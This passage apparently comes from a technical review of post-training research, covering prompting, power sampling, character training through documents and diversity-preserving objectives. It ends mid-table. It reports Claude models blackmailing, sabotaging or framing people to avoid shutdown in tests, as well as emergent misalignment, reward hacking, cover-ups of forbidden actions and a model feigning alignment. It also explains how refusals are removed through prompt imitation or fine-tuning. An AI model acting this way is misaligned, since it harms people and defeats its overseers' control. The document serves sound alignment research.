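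GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of error to show what the extra data improved. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data increased, which accounted for most of the later gains. These results are consistent with LIMA's claim about style, but they show that a small dataset is not enough for every skill.

These results leave open whether the extra examples taught new reasoning or made existing reasoning easier to bring out. A base model may be able to solve a problem and still need thousands of examples before it does so reliably. The question can't be settled from the original hypothesis, because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are not defined in it.

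### Adaptation measured in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those terms with a quantity. They define a task T by a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest computer program that achieves at least that score:

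C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }.

If the program can also use a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length, the shortest length becomes the conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ). The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ) is the information that the model contains about the task. On this account, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

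Nobody can compute these minimum lengths exactly, but any program that reaches the target score gives an upper limit. The researchers therefore built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and some contained a small set of extra weights. They did not count standard software libraries in the lengths.

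They used the model itself to compress any text in the program. A token that the model gives probability p then takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a one-in-eight chance takes 3 bits. At that rate, a worked example of 200 tokens takes about 600 bits, or 75 bytes.

On school mathematics, the three base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent with an empty prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent. For translation from English to French, half a kilobyte raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Following precise instructions took larger programs, and every model scored best at a little over 1.25 megabytes. The researchers mostly used checkpoints from the end of the first stage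 of base training, before Olmo 3's developers added instruction data in a later stage, so the instruction data cannot explain the results.

Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among mid-length programs, and extra weights among the longest. This helps explain how Lin and colleagues could find that a prompt produces a large first gain with very little information, while Raghavendra and colleagues found that further gains need much more. The small SmolLM3 model's mathematics score kept rising until programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

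Post-training still matters on this account because it greatly shortens the program that is still needed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score and 3.1 megabytes to reach its best score for following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought almost no further benefit. The best scores also rose, with SmolLM3's mathematics score going from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. Both models' post-training data included training examples for these two tasks, which could explain part of the effect. In practice, a post-trained model, unlike a base model, performs well when the prompt contains only the question.

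The measure counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so an adapter of a few kilobytes may have taken a large dataset and many training runs to produce. A short program can also change behaviour greatly. An instruction to refuse every harmful request is about as long as an instruction to fulfil every one, so adaptation can be superficial in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' sense and still determine whether a model is safe.

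### Better reasoning from the same base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves scores on mathematics and programming, but many researchers suspect that it mostly raises the probability of solutions that were already likely under the base model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether changing how the base model is sampled could do the same without training. They raise the model's probability for each complete response to a power, usually 4, and sample responses in proportion to the result. With a power of 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

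This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose that one complete solution starts with step A and has a probability of 0.4, while three start with step B and have a probability of 0.2 each. The base model chooses B 60 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first steps, which gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36 and so raises B's probability to 69 per cent. Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions instead gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a total of 0.12, so A becomes the more likely start. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where an attractive first step can lead to many weak continuations.

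Calculating these probabilities exactly would require listing every possible response, which is impossible, so the method approximates the distribution with a standard statistical technique, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The software writes the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after that point, and either keeps the new version or returns to the old one. It is more likely to keep the new version if the base model gives it a higher probability, after a correction for how likely the software was to propose each version. It repeats this process ten times per block.

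For the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this sampler raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 49.6 per cent with ordinary sampling to 74.8, compared with 78.5 after GRPO training on similar problems. On programming, which was not part of the GRPO training, the sampler scored 57.3 and GRPO 53.7. The sampler's answers were also more varied than those of the GRPO-trained model, and it solved more problems when both were allowed many attempts at each one.

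Two details make the result less dramatic. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 alone brought the mathematics score to 69.0, more than three-quarters of the total gain. The largest improvements over GRPO, on programming, came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which had already been post-trained and which GRPO had made worse at programming. Base models' scores are also unusually sensitive to the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a new base model, notes that the quality and length of the worked examples can substantially alter reasoning scores, and that examples can limit a model's reasoning on harder problems.

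The method needs no labellers or answer checker, but it still has an implicit reward. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that the sharpened distribution is the exact solution of the RLHF objective when the reward is the base model's log-probability. With a reward of r = 3β log π₀(y), the formula π₀(y) exp(r/β) becomes π₀(y)⁴. Typicality bias adds a term of the same form to the reward. This reward is useful in mathematics, where the model's most probable solution is often correct, but in a story or a question of opinion it favours the most conventional response.

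Talwar and colleagues also found that the practical samplers mostly keep the candidates to which the base model assigns the highest probability, rather than reaching their target distribution. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B base model, a faster sampler from the same family scored 70.6 per cent in competition mathematics. A simple procedure that extended 16 candidates in parallel and repeatedly copied the four most probable ones scored 70.0 per cent.

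They then trained models to match the intended distribution closely. This failed with the Qwen base model, whose answers became very short because shorter texts have higher total probability. It worked better on the post-trained version of Qwen, where the mathematics score rose from 75.4 per cent at low temperature to 78.4, and the score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 35.1 to 41.0. Sampling can therefore recover much of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model's mathematics, though not for the reason the original theory gives. Faithful sharpening seems to need a model that has already learned how long an answer should be.

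### Refusals and rewritten prompts

Fixed prompts do surprisingly well on safety. On the 200 harmful requests in Lin and colleagues' test, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 1.57 out of 5 with a bare template, 4.29 with URIAL's three examples and 4.97 with eight, compared with 5.00 for the chat model. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 4.88 with only the renewable energy example, which contains no refusal, so the written rules or the assistant's role must have been enough to prompt refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that the rules added nothing on MT-Bench, but they did not test safety, where the rules may matter more.

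Prompting also avoided some excessive caution. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the base model prompted with URIAL answered.

A small amount of SFT gave weaker protection. LIMA's 1,000 examples included 13 in which the assistant fully or partly refused. The model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It failed more often when that intent was implied.

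All of these tests assume that the user leaves the prompt alone. Anyone who has the base model's weights can delete the rules and the refusal example, or replace them with examples in which the assistant complies, and the same technique will then produce a harmful assistant. If a company runs the model and adds the prompt itself, users can't delete it, but they can imitate it. URIAL separates queries from answers with ordinary text headings, so a user's message could include the same headings and an invented answer. Chat models usually mark the speakers with special tokens that a service can keep out of users' messages, and are trained to treat the two sides differently. Lin and colleagues did not test URIAL against users who attack the prompt in this way.

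Long conversations may also weaken refusals, because Lin and colleagues append each exchange to the prompt as a new example. If the model complies with one harmful request, its answer becomes a demonstration for the next request, and the original refusal makes up a shrinking share of the text. The poor follow-up scores on MT-Bench suggest that the prompt's influence on style already weakens after one exchange, but neither study measured whether refusals last through long conversations.

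Training does not make refusals permanent either. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on a little harmful data, and sometimes even on harmless data, can remove a model's safeguards. They predict from their own analysis that alignment reverses more strongly when the model's aligned responses are less varied, and their experiments were consistent with this. They also found that a model that has lost its alignment relearns it faster than it first learned it. Removing trained safeguards this way still takes more effort than removing a prompt, because an attacker needs fine-tuning access and some data rather than just the ability to edit text.

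### The cost of each request

A prompt requires no training, but the model has to process it with every request. URIAL's prompt is 543 tokens long with one example, 1,011 with three and 2,026 with eight. For a 50-token question, the three-example version makes the input about 21 times as long, and a service with a million requests a day would process roughly a billion extra tokens daily. Because the prompt never changes, the software can store the results of processing it and reuse them, which removes most of that work. The stored results take up memory, though, and the model must still take the whole prompt into account for each new token it writes. Selecting different examples for every question loses most of the benefit of reuse.

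Sampling methods require much more computation. Karan and Du estimate that theirs generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers of about 680 tokens. The multiplier grows in proportion to answer length, so it would be 40 at their maximum of 3,072 tokens. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) cut the delay more than tenfold by replacing the repeated rewriting with short trial continuations of the most promising next tokens.

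Even so, training may take less compute overall if the model is heavily used. Karan and Du estimate that answering a set of questions with their sampler takes about as much compute as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size, with eight attempts per question. The developer trains the model once but has to run the sampler for every question. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) combines the two methods by training a model to imitate the sampler's output. Choosing among 16 candidates added 12.4 points to the untrained model's score, and the trained model gained 11.6 of those points while generating a single answer.

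## Shaping a model's character with written text instead of scores

A URIAL prompt makes a base model act as a polite assistant, but only while the prompt is in the context. Training on text that describes the character can make the change last. The text may be a story about an AI system that behaves well, an essay on a company's principles, or a conversation in which an assistant explains its reasons. The model learns by predicting the next token, so this training needs no reward.

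### Post-training as the choice of a character

The main argument for such training comes from the persona selection model, a theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). According to this theory, a language model learns during pretraining to portray many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires it. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Post-training then picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea predates their paper, and janus was among those who described base models in similar terms in 2022.

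The theory makes predictions about how training generalises. Training on a response y to a prompt x makes y more likely, but it should also make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer x with y. In its strictest version, training works like updating on evidence by Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) · P(y | x, character).

Suppose the odds are initially 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a saboteur, and a saboteur is 50 times as likely to answer a plain request with code that hides a security flaw. One such training example lowers the odds to about 2 to 1, and a second to about 1 to 25. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but it explains emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests start to express a wish to harm people, although the training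 data never mentions harming anyone.

A variation on that experiment is better evidence for the theory. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Writing insecure code on request suggests an obedient character instead of a malicious one. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

Training on descriptions can change a model's behaviour too. One group trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told it to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

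Research on models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. In GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters and already exists in the corresponding base models. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be skewed, because patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones.

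### Where the theory may fail

Some model behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered no, and then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent Assistant and failed. This is plausible, but it could explain almost any strange output, which makes the theory hard to refute from behaviour alone.

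Another of their experiments shows that post-training also affects what the model writes as the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin, with heads for a probability exercise and tails for a plan to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across many such prompts, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The Assistant's preferences may influence everything the model writes, or the model may have preferences of its own.

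Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. Suppose a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters has this goal. Giving the Assistant good values would not remove that tendency. The researchers expect much more post-training to create more opportunities for goals to form outside any character, but they did not find the theory less useful during 2025, when companies substantially increased post-training.

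### Adding good examples to pretraining

If the Assistant draws on the text about AI in a model's training data, stories like those of HAL 9000 and the Terminator could make it behave worse. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction.

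The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers generated documents about situations resembling 2,671 of the questions, and none for the rest, to see whether the effect spread to those too. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training, when the prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant.

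| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with related documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore helped more than removing bad ones. The result on the held-back questions rules out simple memorisation of the answers. But the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so the generalisation is modest. Choosing the better of two options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

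Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO training, using Olmo 3's data. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. But the model pretrained on extra examples of bad behaviour also ended up better than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit the simple idea that models copy the behaviour described in their training text. The researchers suggest that post-training may more easily remove behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly.

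The documents can be added late in base training. Adding 500 million tokens of them during the last 1 per cent produced a misalignment rate of 15.2 per cent after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent when about ten times as many tokens were spread throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. With the documents, the average score on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47. Each version had only one training run, so chance could explain part of that drop.

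*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes starting much earlier, during pretraining. Its method attaches first-person reflections, based on a written statement of values, to about 10 per cent of pretraining documents, and post-training links the voice of these reflections to the assistant. The rationale is that values a model learns from the beginning may last longer, though the two-point advantage of early documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment supports this only slightly.

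### Advice, documents and stories for Claude

Anthropic has used similar methods on its commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they dealt with a failure in the Claude 4 models. In fictional tests where Claude worked as an autonomous agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to pursue its goal or avoid being shut down.

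Kutasov and colleagues traced the problem to a gap in Claude's safety training, which was almost entirely chat, whereas the tests involved using tools. They think in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first tried SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which the assistant declined to misbehave. This only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well. They then told the model that wrote the transcripts to be open, honest and respectful of rules, and removed those instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons for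 declining. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

Another dataset achieved the same result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. It consists of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. For example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, asks what went wrong when an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and reversible. The conversations involve no tools and no threat to shut the assistant down.

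The quality of the answers mattered most. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals. Skipping that step raised the trained model's rate of misbehaviour from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

The more important difference appeared in a separate automated assessment of a wider range of misbehaviour, where training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on the advice data had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained this way.

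Kutasov and colleagues regard blackmail in the test as one symptom of a broader failure, so training on that scenario removes the symptom and makes the failure harder to detect. The persona selection model suggests how this happens. An assistant that declines to blackmail an engineer could be principled, timid or merely good at recognising a trap. A transcript of the refusal fits all three, while an explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits fewer. But including reasons cannot fully explain why the advice data did better on the wider assessment, because it also outperformed near-copies of the test that included them. The variety of situations probably matters as well. The advice data was somewhat related to the test, because generating it began with a request for principles relevant to a model that takes extreme action to advance its own interests.

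The other approach was to train a base model on documents before teaching it to chat. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided each into subtypes (such as a French podcast sceptical of AI progress), wrote several examples of each and revised them. All the documents had to be consistent with a world in which Anthropic had published the constitution, but some criticised it. Training on a collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 per cent to 25. Training on a version with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65 to 19 per cent. These rates are for blackmail alone, whereas Sonnet 4's 22 per cent was an average over blackmail, sabotage and framing.

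Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and had nothing to do with blackmail. The narrator describes what an AI character does and how it sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked.

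Models learned the facts of the constitution better from documents than from the same content in question-and-answer form. But they answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, so some of what they had learned was knowledge about a character that did not shape their own answers.

### A stage before reinforcement learning

Training on these datasets requires no reward, but good behaviour still has to be defined. That definition depends on the people who write the constitution and on the model that generates and revises the texts. At Anthropic that model is Claude, which was itself trained with rewards. Anthropic also continues to use reinforcement learning afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect the methods to prevent reward hacking in tasks that encourage it. The texts are therefore better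 understood as a stage before reward optimisation than as an alternative to it.

Training on text changes the reference model π₀, which reinforcement learning then multiplies by exp(r/β) at the RLHF optimum. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the documents reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, which divides the odds of a misaligned choice by about 8.3. With β at 0.05, an average reward advantage of only 0.05 × log 8.3, or about 0.11, for the misaligned choice would cancel that improvement at the optimum. If the reward favours the aligned choice, it adds to the improvement. Many current recipes have no KL penalty, so their starting point matters only through its effect on what the model tries and learns.

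Experiments with reinforcement learning are broadly consistent with this. Kutasov and colleagues further trained small Claude models with rewards for harmless behaviour, and the models previously trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage. The rewards and the documents favoured the same behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which examines document training between pretraining and post-training, describes the evidence on persistence as mixed. It cites another study in which the effects of document training tended to disappear after training for reasoning, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

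In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could change what a model learns from a flawed reward. Models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, which the persona theory attributes to the character that cheating implies. Jose and Stastny added documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that cheating would no longer imply a bad character. They then trained the models on tasks with exploitable rewards. The models described reward hacking favourably but still became strongly misaligned. Inoculation prompting in the same experiment prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but have trouble overriding one established in pretraining.

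In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, one of the three proponents of the persona selection model, judged that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems has included cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so good results on its tests do not establish how its models behave elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes such problems mainly to reinforcement learning that rewards the wrong things when tasks are hard to check, and finds that character training does not overcome this in practice.

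Evan Hubinger of Anthropic expects a harder version of the problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives his early 2024 estimates for three ways training could lead to catastrophe. He put pretraining itself at 5 to 10 per cent, which he has since lowered to 1 to 5 per cent, and reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a bad character at 10 to 15 per cent. His highest estimate, 20 to 25 per cent, was for reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Training on such tasks rewards acquiring resources and influence, and succeeding at them requires pursuing a goal consistently over a long period. Enough of this training could create a new agent instead of bringing out an existing character. Such an agent might pretend to be aligned to keep its goals, and a reward based only on results would not correct those goals. In November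 2025, Hubinger thought companies had done little training of this kind but were moving towards it.

He still recommends character training as a buffer. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find by trial and error which behaviour earns the reward. If documents have already taught it a good character that would also earn the reward, the search is more likely to end with that character.

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that pretraining gives models a large and detailed concept of goodness, and that reinforcement learning selects too weakly for power-seeking to overcome it, especially if developers remove bad characters early. Hubinger replied that if a task can only be done well by seeking power and resources, every model that earns a high reward will seek them, and that a good character in the starting model helps only if a model with that character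 would seek them too.

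## Training and sampling methods that keep diversity

Training on text about a character changes the model that reward optimisation starts from. To keep the finished model's output varied, a developer can also change the optimisation objective, choose preference pairs that favour less common answers, or change how responses are sampled from the finished model. Most of these methods still use a reward, because developers need a way to judge whether the varied answers are good.

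### Separate weights for variety and familiarity

Soft preference learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose, gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty. Training maximises

E[r(y)] + λ · H(π) + β · E[log π₀(y)],

where the entropy term favours variety and the last term favours familiarity. (They write α for the weight λ.) Setting λ equal to β gives the ordinary RLHF objective. The optimum is

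π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/λ) · exp(r(y)/λ),

so a larger λ reduces the effect of a gap in reward. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split among labellers, RLHF with β at 0.1 gives the majority's choice about 98 per cent. Raising λ to 0.2 lowers this to 88 per cent, and raising it to 1 gives the labellers' own split.

Raising λ also weakens the influence of the reference model. With β at 0.1 and λ at 1, a response that the reference model considers a million times less likely than another is treated as only four times less likely, so avoiding nonsense depends mostly on the reward. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values worked best, and suggest that noisy labels are one reason.

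The method also has a version that learns directly from preference pairs, with the loss

−log σ(λ log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)] − β log[π₀(chosen)/π₀(rejected)]).

This is the DPO loss with two weights instead of one, so training should take about as much compute as DPO, and the finished model takes no more compute to run.

The optimum is DPO's optimum with the probability of each response raised to the power β/λ, which resembles sampling at a higher temperature. But ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, so errors accumulate. If a high temperature gives every token a 1 per cent chance of being nonsense, a 200-token answer has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one nonsense token. Flattening the distribution over whole responses preserves their order of probability, so the best response remains the most likely.

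Two sample stories from a DPO model were both about a doctor named Amelia and a close relative. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the stories broke down into fragments of computer code. The soft version used different names and stayed readable.

In a larger test on chat prompts, Slocum and colleagues paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of diversity. On all nine pairs, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO sampled at raised temperatures. It beat every other sampling method they tried, including some that cut off unlikely tokens, on only six pairs.

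Soft preference learning improved problem solving only on hard problems. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest school mathematics problems, it scored 10 per cent higher than DPO and 4 per cent higher than DPO at a raised temperature. On easy and medium problems ordinary DPO did best, because it helps to concentrate on the most likely method when that method usually works. A developer also has to fix λ during training, whereas a user can change the temperature for each request.

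### Equal probability for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues designed MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation) to remove the lead that a likelier answer keeps over an equally rewarded one. It adds a few steps to an ordinary reinforcement learning update:

1. Sample a batch of responses and score them.
2. Among the responses that score at least a threshold τ, choose the one that the reference model considers most likely. This is the anchor, z.
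3. Change the reward of every response y that scores at least τ to r(z) + β[log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]. Leave the other rewards alone.
4. Update the model with the new rewards.

The bonus in step 3 exactly offsets the differences in the probabilities that the reference model assigns to good responses. Multiplying π₀(y) by exp(new reward/β) gives π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good response.

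In the earlier example, a model uses two correct methods 30 and 2 per cent of the time, and each has a reward of 1. The first is the anchor and keeps its reward. With β at 0.1, the second gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 15, or about 0.27. The target then gives each method about 50 per cent, compared with 94 and 6 per cent under ordinary RLHF.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on the task of picking 1 or 2. Nearly all their ordinary runs had collapsed onto one number, but many runs with MARA gave the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format.

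Results for chat were weaker. The training algorithm averaged 3.88 distinct responses in ten without MARA, 4.14 with MARA, and 4.62 with MARA and the direction of the KL penalty reversed. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so the gain from MARA alone could be chance. Scores from a reward model not used in training rose from 1.28 to 1.45 and 1.60. But the responses were no more varied in meaning than without MARA, and were less varied than before any of this training. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality. For chat, this experiment supports the claim about quality better than the claim about diversity.

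MARA adds almost no computation, but it depends heavily on the threshold τ. It does not distinguish between responses above τ by quality. The bonus is largest for the responses the reference model was least likely to write, so if the reward model overrates a strange response, MARA would reinforce it more than ordinary training does. GX-Chen and colleagues did not test for this.

### Credit shared among outcomes

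*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward for an outcome by the outcome's current probability. The method estimates this probability from how often the outcome appears in a group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose 12 of 16 responses give one correct answer, three give another and one is wrong. A correct answer earns 1. After scaling, each of the 12 common answers earns 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each of the three rarer ones earns 1/0.1875, or 5.33. Both answers now earn 16 in total, so the more common one no longer has an advantage. A minimum value for the frequency stops a single rare response from dominating the update.

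The test was HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known, finite set of valid solutions. The table shows the percentage of these solutions that trained models found with the same number of samples.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5 | 60.7 |

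These are the largest gains from any change to the objective discussed here, but they depend on the settings. On the causal task, 43.9 per cent was the best score from 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency. With groups of four, the score was 17.6 per cent, barely above GRPO's.

The method also needs a way to tell when two responses count as the same outcome. Comparing causal graphs is easy, but 16 stories will all be worded differently. Each would then have a frequency of 1/16, so the scaling would multiply every reward by the same number and change nothing. The method would first have to group responses by plot or idea.

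Reward-model scores cause a further difficulty when the language model is meant to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. Rewards of 0.41 and 0 give a split of 100 to 0, while adding 1 to both gives about 58 to 42, even though the two sets of rewards describe the same preferences. Verifiable rewards avoid this problem because a wrong answer has a natural score of 0.

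Researchers have also used MARA and inverse probability scaling to train models that design drug molecules. On one task, MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, and inverse probability scaling raised it from 5,695 to 7,371. The starting figures differ although both studies used the same baseline algorithm, so the gains are not directly comparable.

### A mix of perspectives set by the developer

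Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear. If p is the model's current distribution over perspectives and q is the developer's target, training maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − γ · KL(p ‖ q),

where γ is the weight of the new penalty. They prove that at the optimum the share of each perspective s is proportional to

p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) · q(s)^a, with a = γ/(β + γ),

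where p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. Within each perspective, the distribution of responses stays as RLHF would have it, so the model still gives the best-rewarded version of each view.

In the 60/40 example with β at 0.1, a 50/50 target lowers the majority view's share from 98 per cent to 88 per cent when γ is 0.1, and to 59 per cent when γ is 1. If γ stays at 1 and β drops to almost zero, the new penalty keeps the minority view at about 40 per cent, whereas ordinary RLHF would eliminate it.

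In the practical version, stance-distribution matching, an AI judge decides which prompts touch on the chosen dimension and places each response on a seven-point scale between that dimension's two ends. Software keeps a running count of recent positions and adds log(q/p) to the reward, where q is the target share for the response's position and p is its recent share. If the target for a position is 25 per cent and only 5 per cent of recent responses took it, the reward for the next response at that position increases by 1.6.

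The count covers all relevant prompts together, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target while always answering one question from an individualist point of view and another from a collectivist one. Dierking and colleagues argue that the overall mix is what matters in deployment.

Dierking and colleagues report two preliminary runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each run combined a reward favouring one end of one cultural dimension with a target mix on another. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second, while the reward continued to push its own dimension towards one side. In the second run, most of the improvement came from a drop in neutral answers from 24 to 14 per cent. They did not test whether the method preserves steerability. The method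 requires a judge's verdict on every relevant response during training.

### Preference pairs that favour less common answers

A developer can also keep the DPO objective and change the data. DivPO, by Lanchantin and colleagues, divides the responses to a prompt into a high-reward and a low-reward group. It then pairs the most unusual high-reward response, as the chosen one, with the least unusual low-reward response. Because the chosen response is both better and less common, DPO can fit the pair by learning about quality alone.

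Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, propose ReDiPO, a method that tries to restore the diversity lost in post-training while keeping the model aligned. It samples 16 responses to each prompt from both a base model and the corresponding instruct model, which has been post-trained to follow instructions. The instruct model then rewrites each base response in its own style while keeping the subject. The base responses contain ideas that post-training has made rare, and the rewriting turns them into usable answers.

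An AI judge then removes unsafe responses, and a reward model removes those that score well below the instruct model's average. Each remaining response gets a diversity score of 1 minus its similarity to the most similar other response. If two stories about ghosts have a similarity of 0.95, and a story about a spider has a similarity of 0.65 to the closer of the two, the ghost stories each score 0.05 and the spider story scores 0.35. ReDiPO pairs only responses with similar rewards and marks the one with the higher diversity score as chosen. It then keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest diversity gaps and runs ordinary DPO on them.

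Samuel and colleagues trained three models on about 5,500 prompts for open questions, brainstorming and creative writing. The table's first four columns of figures show the average number of distinct answers out of ten. The last two show the percentage of harmful requests fulfilled and the percentage of precise instructions followed, each before and after ReDiPO.

| Model | Base | Instruct | DivPO | ReDiPO | Harmful requests | Instructions |
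|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
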